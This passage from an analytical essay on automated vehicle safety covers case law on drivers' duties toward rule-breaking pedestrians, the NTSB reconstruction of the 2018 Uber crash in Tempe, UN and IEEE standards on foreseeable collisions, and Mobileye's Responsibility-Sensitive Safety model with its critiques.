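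At the time, a claimant whose own carelessness had contributed to an accident usually recovered nothing. In *Davies v. Mann*, the waggon owner's lawyer argued that the donkey's owner had acted illegally and should therefore lose. But the trial judge had told the jury to find for the donkey's owner if the driver could have avoided the accident with ordinary care, and the jury awarded him 40 shillings. The appeal judges upheld the verdict. They reasoned that otherwise a man could justify driving over goods left on the highway, or "even over a man lying asleep there" (extracted in Whitney).

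Lawyers turned this into the doctrine of the last clear chance, which is how H2O's *Davies v. Mann* labels the case. The doctrine places the loss on whoever had the last real opportunity to avoid the harm, even if someone else was careless first. It was crude because one side had to bear the whole loss, and most courts now divide damages instead. The reasoning about the sleeping man still applies however courts divide damages, so drivers must try not to hit even a person who should not be in the road.

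An automated vehicle will often have the last chance to avoid a collision, because a person who steps out while looking the other way can't avoid it. But the vehicle must have a real opportunity to do so. The waggon driver could have seen the donkey on the open road and slowed down, whereas the driver in *Chan* had 0.6 seconds to react.

### Four cases on the street

When a ball rolls out between two parked cars, a careful driver brakes even if no child is in sight, because one may be running after it. On the BGH's reasoning, the driver can no longer rely on others to obey the rules once the ball appears, since a conscientious driver must allow for some violations that are not yet visible. English judges expect a similar response to children at play. In *AB v Main*, which Worthington and Madan describe, a driver saw several boys playing on the pavement with no adult present and kept going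 at 30 mph or just under. One of the boys, aged eight, ran into the road. The judge held that she should have slowed to 25 mph or less, covered the brake and moved out towards the centre of the road.

An ADS might detect the ball sooner than a person would, but that doesn't help if its software treats the ball only as a small object that the car can safely hit. The software has to predict that a child its sensors have not detected may run after the ball. People can predict this because they have been children or known them, but developers have to build the prediction into the software in some other way.

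An adult waiting at a red pedestrian signal is the easiest of the four cases. Drivers may proceed at a normal speed, relying on the adult to wait, until the adult starts to move towards the road or otherwise seems about to cross. *Sandra Zanatta v Metroline Travel Limited* (2023), a Court of Appeal case that involved no pedestrian signal, shows how late that can be. A London bus driver saw a woman in a hood on the pavement. When she moved towards the kerb, he eased off the accelerator and began to brake lightly. She then stepped out without looking and was in the road for at most two seconds before the bus hit her. The trial judge found that she had not been a hazard when the driver first saw her, and that "no motorist would proceed anywhere in reasonable time" if every pedestrian on a pavement were a reason to slow down. The appeal judges agreed that the driver had taken reasonable care.

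Part of that reasoning depends on the limits of human attention. The trial judge accepted that the driver had probably not watched the woman throughout, because he also had to watch the road, his mirrors, a traffic island and some roadworks barriers. An ADS with sensors on every side can track her the whole time, and its log may record exactly when she turned towards the road, so an operator could not fairly use the bus driver's excuse. The vehicle still would not have to crawl past her, because an adult standing on a pavement looks much the same however closely the sensors follow her, and better perception gives earlier warning only if people give some sign before they step out.

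A driver's duty towards a drunk person at the kerb depends on how that person behaves, since the driver cannot measure how much they have drunk. In *Stewart v Glaze*, another of Worthington and Madan's cases, a man who had been drinking left his friend at a bus stop and walked out in front of a car without warning. The driver was doing 31 mph in a 30 mph zone and was not liable. In *Eagle v Chambers*, the driver was liable for hitting a distressed 17-year-old who was walking unsteadily along the carriageway, and who had been there long enough for bystanders and other drivers to urge her to stop. The driver had been drinking and saw her only at the last moment. Anyone keeping a proper lookout would have had ample reason not to rely on her to act safely.

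An ADS could measure how far a person sways over several seconds and from a greater distance, so it should stop relying on that person sooner. The operator may also know the street. In *Parker v McLaren*, a cab driver hit a man who stepped out in the centre of York on a Saturday night. The court found the movement sudden but not entirely unexpected, because the driver agreed that such behaviour was common in his experience. In *Ehrari v Curry*, it counted against a lorry driver that he had stopped to let children cross at almost the same spot two days earlier. A robotaxi company can pool what all its vehicles have recorded on a street. If courts treat this record as they treated these two drivers' memories, the company will find it much harder than any individual driver to call a pedestrian's behaviour unexpected.

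When a car approaches a stop sign too fast, physics can settle when reliance must end. The constant deceleration that it needs in order to stop at the line is

required deceleration = speed² ÷ (2 × distance to the line)

At 30 miles an hour, the other car must brake at 2.2 metres per second squared to stop within 40 metres, which is ordinary braking. The figure rises to 4.5 at 20 metres, which is abrupt, and to 7 at about 13 metres. Any closer, and even hard braking on a dry road won't stop the car in time. A careful driver on the main road starts slowing down when the other car would already have to brake unusually hard, because waiting for proof that it cannot stop often means reacting too late.

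Courts have disagreed about how far drivers must allow for others breaking the rules. Commercial Motor's *safety run wild* criticises *Lang v London Transport Executive*, in which an English judge put a third of the blame on a bus driver who had not checked whether a motorcyclist would emerge from a side road marked "Slow". Scottish judges had taken the opposite line in a similar case, and one of them objected to making every driver on a main road slow to 10 mph at each side road in broad daylight. This worry has less force for an ADS, which can measure the speed of approaching vehicles many times a second and slow down only for those that are not braking as they should. It would still have to allow for vehicles hidden by a hedge or a parked lorry.

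The same standard can therefore require more of an ADS than of a person. Operators could cite the Court of Appeal's statement about the bus driver that the law requires only reasonable driving, not perfection, but legal tests often take account of what a particular driver knew. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) quotes the British offence of careless driving, under which courts consider any circumstances "shown to have been within the knowledge of the accused" as well as those a careful driver would have noticed. Nobody has yet settled how this applies to software. If a camera recorded a man swaying at the kerb but the software never classified the movement as a warning, lawyers could argue either way about whether the operator knew.

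### Whether breaking a rule forfeits protection

These legal rules mostly cover what drivers can expect and leave open whether people who break traffic rules deserve less protection. Some experts believe they do. Two interviewees in *All things equal*, a study of how specialists in autonomous vehicles reason about crash dilemmas, said a pedestrian who broke the rules would bear all responsibility for a fatal collision. *All things equal* reads the German ethics guidelines in a similar way, as assigning more risk to pedestrians who bring risk into a situation, for example by crossing on red. Another participant called the idea of regulating the road for pedestrians "unethical".

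The best-known evidence of public opinion is the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Visitors to a website saw a driverless car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should kill. The researchers varied who was in each group and whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and collected about 40 million decisions from around the world. People tended to spare those crossing legally, but this preference varied between countries and was weaker than the preferences for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as evidence that what people want from automated vehicles varies between cultures, and notes the criticism that vehicles will rarely face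 such stark choices.

The result only weakly supports forfeiture. Participants had to kill somebody, so lawfulness could serve as a tie-breaker, and nobody asked them whether a car should slow down less for a jaywalker. When other researchers had people choose between hitting a group in the road and driving onto a sidewalk to hit fewer people, lawfulness hardly mattered. According to *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, participants drove onto the sidewalk in roughly 90% of trials, and only 2.6% of participants never did.

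According to *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles*, the philosopher Antti Kauppinen holds that people who drive are morally responsible for the harm they cause in a collision, however careful they were, because they chose an activity that threatens others. Pedestrians and cyclists threaten others much less because they are lighter and slower. A vehicle could therefore expose its own occupants to more of the risk in a critical situation. Ricci, Shergold and Parkhurst (2021) report in *How should automated vehicles (AVs) interpret the rules of the road?* that a 2020 review of the British Highway Code followed similar reasoning, proposing that those who can do the greatest harm should have the greatest responsibility to reduce it.

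The same summary cites another philosopher, Berkey, who would share risk equally unless there is a compelling reason not to, such as that some people introduced the risk in the first place. This exception could count against the jaywalker, who introduced a risk by stepping out, or against the passenger, who had already introduced one by sending a heavy vehicle down the street. The vehicle is what makes the encounter deadly, which favors Kauppinen's argument. But the argument fits a robotaxi less well than a private car, because the company that runs the robotaxi and profits from the trip is not inside it. Shifting risk onto the occupants would put it on a passenger who may be a child or someone who cannot drive.

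According to Reed and colleagues, an expert group that advised the European Commission in 2020 asked that automated vehicles "decrease, or at least do not increase" physical harm to their users and to the road users they interact with, compared with conventional driving. This was the group's main recommendation on safety, and it covers jaywalkers too, because it does not make protection depend on obeying the law. The group also recommended thinking carefully about when the vehicles themselves might break traffic rules, for instance because strict compliance would be more dangerous. The 18 experts whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed also put safety ahead of strict compliance when they discussed how a car should overtake a cyclist on a road with double yellow lines. If it can be right for a vehicle to break a rule, it is odd to treat every breach by a pedestrian as a reason to protect them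 less.

Jaywalking is also too minor a wrong for anyone to lose their claim to safety over it. Where it is illegal, the usual penalty is a fine, and a serious injury is grossly disproportionate to that. A vehicle also cannot tell in the available time whether the person in front of it is reckless, confused, drunk or running from somebody. Defenders of forfeiture can reply that when somebody must bear a risk, it is fairer to place it on the person who created it than on someone who did nothing wrong, and that doing so is not a punishment.

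That reply works only where the risk has to fall on one person or another. Usually the vehicle can avoid endangering a jaywalker by delaying its passenger a few seconds. In the hard case, which the sidewalk study takes from the philosophers Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, two people walk carelessly in front of an automated vehicle that can avoid them only by swerving onto the sidewalk and hitting somebody else. Most participants in that study would probably have swerved. But the person on the sidewalk took no part in creating the danger and had every right to rely on cars staying off the sidewalk. The vehicle should stay on the road and brake as hard as it can. The two people are entitled to that braking even though they should not be there.

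## Which rule-breaking an automated vehicle must be designed for

Developers have to decide what a vehicle should be designed to expect of other people before it goes on the road, whereas a court decides what a driver should have expected after a crash has happened. The best-documented case of developers getting this wrong is that of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe on 18 March 2018.

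### Tempe, second by second

Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue just before 10 p.m., 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo with a test driver at the wheel, was approaching at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's own data to reconstruct how the software had classified her and where it had predicted she would go. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

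| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
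| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and directly in its way |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. Unknown objects had no goal either, so it treated them as stationary. The sensors tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds as she walked towards the car's lane, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the positions that showed she was moving sideways.

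At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres, so it had programmed a one-second delay for emergencies, called action suppression. During the delay, the car held off braking while the software checked the hazard and the test driver had a chance to take over. The car did not alert the driver when the delay began.

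When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the hardest braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision. For that case, Uber had designed the car only to sound a warning and slow down gradually. The test driver began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The delay looks like the worst part of this design, but removing it would probably not have saved Herzberg. When the emergency began, the car was doing 43 mph, or 19.3 metres a second, and was about 22 metres away from her. To stop in time it needed a deceleration of

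19.3² ÷ (2 × 22) ≈ 8.5 metres per second squared

Uber limited the car's deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which braking could build up to 5 metres per second cubed. Under those limits, a car that started braking at once would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph. If the system had made a correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 48 metres away, the car could have stopped with a deceleration of just over 4 metres per second squared, well within Uber's limits.

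The Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off to avoid radar interference, might have done better. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's crossing with the standard system on. In 17, braking gave her time to get clear, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

### What the design left out

The NTSB wrote that the system design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", though the details in its report are slightly less damning. The software could use a person's observed speed to predict that they would cross mid-block, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. But it never assigned the goal of crossing to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk. It could therefore predict a car's lawful path along a lane almost by default, but it needed several consecutive correct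 classifications to predict a jaywalker's path, and it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

Uber had foreseen that its cars would meet jaywalkers, but it relied on the test driver to deal with them. Its test drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves, and Uber used motorised dummies to train drivers to look out for them. Its cars had also driven this route about 50,000 times.

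A developer who checked only the local crash history might have concluded that people on foot were no hazard on that stretch of road, because nobody had recorded a pedestrian death or injury there in the ten years before the crash. Counting people would have shown that they used the road. When the city did so for one day in June 2018, it found 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists along about 500 feet of road that had no pavement, though a musical event nearby probably raised the count.

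The NTSB listed the test driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause, ahead of the software. It found that her phone, on which she had been streaming a television show, distracted her throughout the trip. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

The NTSB also named three contributing failures by Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of its test drivers, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop checking a machine that rarely fails. It attributed all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight of testing by Arizona's transport department. Prosecutors later charged the test driver and not Uber, but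 the NTSB does not assign blame or liability.

The causes are in this order because the car had a human backup. A driverless robotaxi has nobody on board to take over, so the same gap in its predictions would probably come first. Uber closed the gap fairly quickly by adding midblock crossing to the goals its software could predict for pedestrians, keeping an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and removing the delay. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, six months after it happened, the car recognised Herzberg from 88 metres away and braked in time to avoid her.

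### Where current rules draw the line

UN Regulation 157 on motorway lane-keeping has been in force since January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record. It originally limited speed to 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulation, describes an amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes. Under the regulation's central clause, the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable", as quoted in *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment* (Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos, 2023) and many other papers.

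The clause's second sentence, which people quote less often, requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another, according to the copy on the legal site Lexploria. It does not mention foreseeability. Together, the two sentences suggest that a manufacturer has to prepare for foreseeable events, but the car must still do what it can to avoid a collision when something unforeseen happens.

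The regulation also treats some unlawful behaviour as foreseeable. It applies to roads where pedestrians are banned, yet its original version required the car to avoid a pedestrian crossing in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If a motorway system must allow for pedestrians who are there unlawfully, there seems to be little reason to exempt an automated city taxi.

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, covers the assumptions about other road users that are used in safety-related models. These models are formal rules that software can use to decide, for instance, how large a gap to leave. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is one. Every such model needs assumed limits on what other road users will do, because no gap is large enough if the car in front can stop instantly. For common situations, the standard lists the assumptions a developer has to consider,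 such as how fast another road user might be moving, how hard they might brake or accelerate, how quickly they might move sideways and how long they might take to react. The developer or regulator chooses the numbers for each.

Stating a limit on how people move makes a conditional safety claim much easier to check, since an outsider can compare the limit with how people really move. These limits also have little to do with traffic law. A person's top walking speed is the same whether the signal is red or green. The software can also apply a limit to an object it has not identified.

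A limit like that could have made a difference in Tempe. When the car was 3.9 seconds away, Herzberg had just entered the lane to its left, which was 4.1 metres wide. If the software had assumed that any unidentified object might move sideways at 1.4 metres a second, an ordinary walking pace, it would have calculated that she could reach the car's lane in about three seconds, before the car had passed. However, the same assumption would also make the car slow down for plastic bags and other harmless objects beside its lane.

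Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles, aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making the roads safer overall. The Act does not list which violations by other road users a vehicle must handle, but English courts have decided over decades what careful drivers should expect near schools, pubs and parked buses, and much of that case law could apply to automated vehicles. The government asked for evidence on the principles in June 2025, when it planned to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

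It is difficult to test a vehicle against a driver defined only in law. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance on the nearly identical phrase in the new UN rules, "competent and careful". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), manufacturers would have to explain how they worked out this driver's level of safety and how they allowed for national differences. They could use a reference driver, usually a computer model put in the same situation as the vehicle, or assess the vehicle's driving behaviour directly.

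Direct assessment is at an early stage. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* describes a method in which expert assessors ride with human drivers and record their opinions of the driving, from which researchers work out acceptable distances and speeds. So far, researchers have tried it only for following another car on a motorway. Using it in cities would require separate values for many more situations and for different driving cultures.

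### The 2026 UN rules

In June, the UN vehicle forum adopted rules for fully automated driving in two versions, because countries belong to different treaties. Regulation 185, the version for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July that the regulation would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them objected within six months, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027.

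The other version, Global Technical Regulation 26, covers the United States among other countries. The American road safety regulator's *Notice and Request for Comment* (NHTSA, 2026) explains that each signatory is expected to start writing such a regulation into its own law, but may give notice that it cannot. American operators therefore do not have to follow it yet.

Neither version precisely defines which behaviour is foreseeable. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) describe rules that depend less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring once the vehicles are on the road. An annex does list behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals. In May an expert from Sentient Futures proposed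 including animals in the definition of "other road user", and some other experts asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects.

The question about insects is reasonable because any duty to respond to others needs a lower limit. Negotiators have not finished setting that limit. The agenda for a working group meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, includes "competent and careful driver assessments".

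### Turning "foreseeable" into a number

De Gelder and Op den Camp (2022) propose a quantitative method for deciding which collisions are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. They argue that it would show developers, authorities and users how much risk remains once a system is on the road. In the slides for their talk, *What collisions are reasonably foreseeable and preventable?* (2022), they apply the method to three motorway events: a car ahead braking, a car cutting in, and the approach to a slower vehicle.

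To illustrate this kind of calculation, suppose engineers record 10,000 cut-ins on the motorways around one city. Each time, they measure the gap between the automated car and the vehicle that has just moved in front of it. A lognormal curve fits these measurements well, meaning that the logarithms of the gaps follow a bell curve. The median gap is 25 metres, and the standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.5.

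The engineers then choose a threshold and treat anything more extreme as unforeseeable. If they ignore the closest one in 10,000 cut-ins, the system has to be ready for gaps down to 3.9 metres, or down to 2.3 metres if they ignore only the closest one in a million.

To find out how often a fleet will meet the cases they ignored, they need to know how often cut-ins happen. Suppose a car meets one every 10 miles. A one-in-a-million cut-in then happens once in 10 million miles. For a fleet that covers 4 million miles a week, the interval between such events is

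10,000,000 ÷ 4,000,000 = 2.5 weeks

or about 17 days. With the looser cut-off of one in 10,000, the fleet would meet 40 "unforeseeable" cut-ins every week.

Many of these would end harmlessly, and this is where "preventable" comes in. If the vehicle cutting in is travelling 5 metres a second (11 mph) slower than the automated car, the gap needed to avoid a collision by braking is

gap = reaction time × speed difference + speed difference² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

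At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, a person who takes a second to react needs about 6.8 metres to avoid a collision, while an ADS that reacts in a tenth of a second needs about 2.3. Both figures ignore the time brakes take to build up force. So if a slower car cuts in 4 metres ahead, an ADS could prevent the collision by braking but a human driver could not. The ADS would be excused for hitting the car if a regulator asked only what a careful human could have prevented, but not under the second sentence of the clause in Regulation 157.

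### What the cut-off hides

A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet the one-in-a-million cut-in about once in 830 years, and nobody would blame them for never having thought about it. The hypothetical fleet meets it 21 times a year, and its operator knows this will happen, though not on which day or to which car. Human drivers would respond in different ways, and some would cope. Every car in the fleet runs the same software, so if the developers left out a suitable response, every car will lack it.

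The problem gets worse when a developer applies the cut-off to each behaviour separately, because of the heavy-tailed hazards that Koopman and Widen warn about. Suppose there are 1,000 strange things that people do on the road, and each happens once in 10 million miles. Each might seem rare enough to leave out, but together they happen once in every 10,000 miles, and this fleet would meet 400 of them a week. A developer therefore needs a limit on the total risk from everything left out, as well as a limit for each behaviour.

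The numbers also depend on the data used to estimate them. In 10,000 recorded cut-ins, the engineers should expect to see about one gap shorter than 3.9 metres and probably none shorter than 2.3, so the second figure is an extrapolation from the shape of the curve. Suppose the operator expands to another city, where the median gap is the same but the spread is 10% larger, with a standard deviation of 0.55. A passenger might not notice any difference between drivers in the two cities, but gaps shorter than 2.3 metres would be almost eight times as common, and a fleet of the same size would meet one about every two days.

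*Operationalization* notes that organisations usually collect their data from a single region or country, and describes European projects that link the resulting databases so that developers can search all of them. This should help if someone has already collected data in the relevant city. Differences between places are probably larger for pedestrians, because local customs about crossing the road vary so much.

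How rare an event is also depends on how it is described, and more data can't solve that problem. A company could make almost any crash look unforeseeable by describing it in enough detail. A woman pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue at 9.58 on a Sunday night may never have occurred before in Uber's records, but a person crossing away from a crosswalk was routine. Likewise, pogo-stick riders are very rare on city streets, but people moving irregularly at about jogging speed are not.

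The most sensible description of a case is the broadest one that calls for the same response. A car should slow down for Herzberg whether or not she has a bicycle, so the bicycle should not make her case count as rarer. This is another reason to favour assumptions like those in IEEE 2846, which concern how far and how fast something can move rather than what it is.

The choice of cut-off is a value judgement. In their slides, de Gelder and Op den Camp list the exact threshold for "reasonably foreseeable" as an open question, along with how to model a skilled and attentive driver. Traffic data can show that moving the cut-off from one in 10,000 to one in a million reduces the fleet's unplanned events from 40 a week to one every 17 days, but not whether the reduction is worth the slower trips and extra braking it would require. Nor can the data settle whether the people who would bear the remaining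 risk should have a say. A threshold based on frequency alone also ignores severity, so a rare event that dents a bumper counts the same as an equally rare one that kills a child.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test vehicles without first ruling out rare cases. The method simulates traffic based on recorded human driving, but makes dangerous behaviour much more frequent than it really is and corrects for this when counting crashes. If the simulation makes a certain cut-in 1,000 times as common, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. This gives an estimate of the overall crash rate without the billions of miles that ordinary testing would need. The estimate still depends on the recorded driving, so it leaves out any behaviour that the simulated road users cannot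 produce.

Liu and colleagues also cite a study finding that more than 90% of automated vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If that is right, developers who focus on strange events may neglect ordinary driving. The crash in Tempe was not particularly strange either, since it began with a person crossing a road. But the 90% figure counts crashes, not injuries, so it does not show that strange events matter little.

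Operators can also revise the cut-off as their cars record more events, including near misses. A European Commission paper on warning signs, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), used a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving fairly well, scoring 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If one kind of behaviour keeps leading to near misses, the operator should treat it as foreseeable before it injures anybody.

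### Why there has to be some limit

A developer can fairly reply that a vehicle prepared for everything could not move. Suppose two cars, each travelling at 30 mph, approach in opposite lanes and will pass a metre apart. If the other driver swerves with a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, their car covers that metre in about 0.6 seconds, while the gap between the cars shrinks by 17 metres. An automated car cannot stop in the time it has left, and stopping would not help much because the other car would still hit it. A vehicle that had to guarantee its safety against such swerves could not use a two-way street.

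This defence succeeds, but it justifies much less than Uber's design assumed. Relying on oncoming drivers to stay in their lane is reasonable because they very rarely swerve without warning, and because the only complete precaution is to stay off the road. In Tempe, however, people often crossed away from crosswalks, and the precaution was a software change that Uber made within six months. Whether a design must handle a behaviour should therefore depend on how burdensome the precaution is, as well as how often the behaviour occurs. Even a fairly rare behaviour can belong in the design if the precaution is easy to take, but a more common one might not if the only remedy is to drive very slowly everywhere.

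Negotiators on the UN rules face a version of this problem when they decide which events manufacturers must report. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* describes a proposal to stop giving "collision" as an example of a failure to meet the requirements. The stated reasons are that the automated vehicle does not cause some collisions and that others are unavoidable, such as those with road users who appear suddenly. That is true, but labelling a collision unavoidable should not excuse a manufacturer from answering Koopman's question about whether the vehicle had already slowed down.

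Even when an event really is beyond the limit, the vehicle should respond to it. Uber's software was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. If full braking at 7 metres per second squared had been available as soon as the software registered the emergency, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 18 mph instead of 39, and she would have had a much better chance of surviving.

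## Being free of blame and avoiding the crash

A developer who knows how people behave on the road still has to decide how much the car must do to protect them. Researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology that Intel bought in 2017, tried to answer this mathematically. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), one of the models whose assumptions IEEE 2846 covers.

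"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues for a proof of safety because statistical testing would take too long. It estimates that human drivers in the United States have about one fatal crash per million hours of driving, and assumes that the public will demand that machines be a thousand times safer. Testing a vehicle against that standard on the road would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph, and any change to the planning software would require repeating the test.

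### Five rules and a limited aim

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues began by giving up on a car that is never in a crash, since a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop the vehicles around it from hitting it. They aimed instead for a car that will "never be part of the *cause* of an accident", and that is careful enough to make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. RSS tries to meet this aim with five rules:

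1. Don't run into anyone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
5. Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

The third rule means that having priority does not entitle a car to hit someone who fails to give way. In one example, a car is stuck in a junction after its light has turned red. An approaching driver with a green light must stop if there is enough room. Similarly, a car with a green light can approach a crossing at normal speed even if a pedestrian is waiting there. If the pedestrian walks out against the signal, the car must stop if it has room. If it doesn't have room and hits them, RSS does not hold the car responsible. This is close to the German principle of trust, but with a formula for when a car must stop relying on others to obey the rules.

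The fifth rule also requires the car to look for an evasive manoeuvre when another road user behaves improperly and ordinary braking will not prevent a collision, but the manoeuvre must follow the rules towards everybody else. An RSS car would swerve into an empty lane to miss a jaywalker, but not onto a pavement where somebody is standing.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if all road users followed the rules, there would be no collisions. They reason that two road users must come dangerously close before they can collide. The rules define "dangerously close" so that when two road users reach that point, they still have enough room for the required response. If both respond properly, they either return to a safe distance or stop without touching. The same reasoning applies the next time they get close.

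This result, which they call "utopia", is a conditional safety claim like Andrew Ng's, because it holds only if everybody complies. RSS improves on Ng's request in one respect, by specifying what the car must do when somebody doesn't comply. But it does not guarantee that this will prevent a crash, and when it doesn't, the rules of RSS determine who was responsible. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates RSS as an obligation not to drive aggressively and a permission to drive assertively, and points out that the line between aggressive and assertive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

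### The gap behind the car in front

The rule against hitting anyone from behind is the easiest to calculate. The following car must leave a gap of at least

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² ÷ (2 b_min) − v_f² ÷ (2 b_max)

where

- d is the smallest safe gap between the two cars, or zero if the formula gives a negative number
- v_r is the speed of the rear car
- v_f is the speed of the front car
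- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the rear car's response time
- a is the most that the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b_min is the least braking that the rear car will then apply
- b_max is the hardest braking expected of the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping.

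Take two cars travelling at 20 metres a second (45 mph). The rear car responds in half a second, might accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared in that time, and then brakes at 4 or more. It expects the front car to brake at no more than 8. The smallest safe gap is

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres

or about two seconds of travel. If the front car brakes at 10 instead, it stops within 20 metres rather than 25, and the rear car needs about 45.4 metres. A rear car that left 40.4 metres has kept the rule, but in the worst case it is 5 metres short and runs into the stationary car at about 14 mph.

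This crash happens only if several things go wrong together. If the rear car held its speed during the response time instead of accelerating, it would stop with about 40 centimetres to spare. A mistake about the front car's brakes may therefore be harmless if the other assumptions were too pessimistic, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof no longer rules out a crash.

Even more oddly, RSS holds the front car responsible for that crash, because it braked harder than b_max with another car close behind, which RSS forbids. The rear car followed every rule. Under RSS, a driver who braked at 10 metres per second squared to save a child would be responsible for being hit from behind. Few people would blame that driver, and a court would probably ask why the second car was following so closely.

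Raising b_max makes such cases rarer but lengthens the gap the rear car must leave. If the rear car assumed that the car in front could stop instantly, it would have to leave 65.4 metres at this speed, and more on a motorway. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because the values determine what each driver may assume about everybody else.

### Ice, brakes and things the sensors miss

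The mathematics of the car-following rule has held up well. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof that a car obeying the rule will not hit the car in front if the proof's assumptions hold. Critics have mostly asked how a car could know that those assumptions hold.

The most detailed criticism came from a project paid for by Intel, where one of the researchers, Weast, worked. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines what happens when nobody knows exactly how hard either car can brake. The front car may have better brakes or tyres than expected, while the rear car's brakes may be wet, worn or overheated. Slopes and bends also reduce the braking available. Two cars on the same stretch of road can have different grip, for instance if the first brakes in a cleared wheel track and the second brakes on ice slightly to one side.

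In one calculation of safe gaps, two cars are travelling at 25 metres a second (56 mph). With good brakes on a dry road, the rear car needs about 40 metres. If it might be on ice and the car in front might stop almost instantly, it needs 727 metres. A car therefore has to adjust its gap to the conditions, because always leaving 727 metres would make it useless in summer and always leaving 40 would make it dangerous in winter.

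Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula misses some collisions because it compares only where the two cars come to rest. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second, but this time the rear car can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the front car at only 4. The rear car's total stopping distance is so much shorter that the formula gives a safe gap of zero. Yet the rear car keeps going for half a second while the front car is already slowing, so it needs a gap of about 1.9 metres to avoid a collision before the cars stop. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the rear car has the weaker brakes. Koopman and colleagues added a term to cover it.

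Koopman and colleagues' main remedy is to divide the vehicle's operating conditions into many small sets, called micro operational design domains (micro-ODDs), such as a flat, dry motorway or a hill with patches of ice. Engineers can prove that the car keeps a safe gap within each set, but the car then has to identify which set it is in. This moves the uncertainty somewhere easier to check, because a company can measure how often its cars mistake an icy road for a dry one, though Koopman and colleagues admit that the approach may look like "just shuffling uncertainty around".

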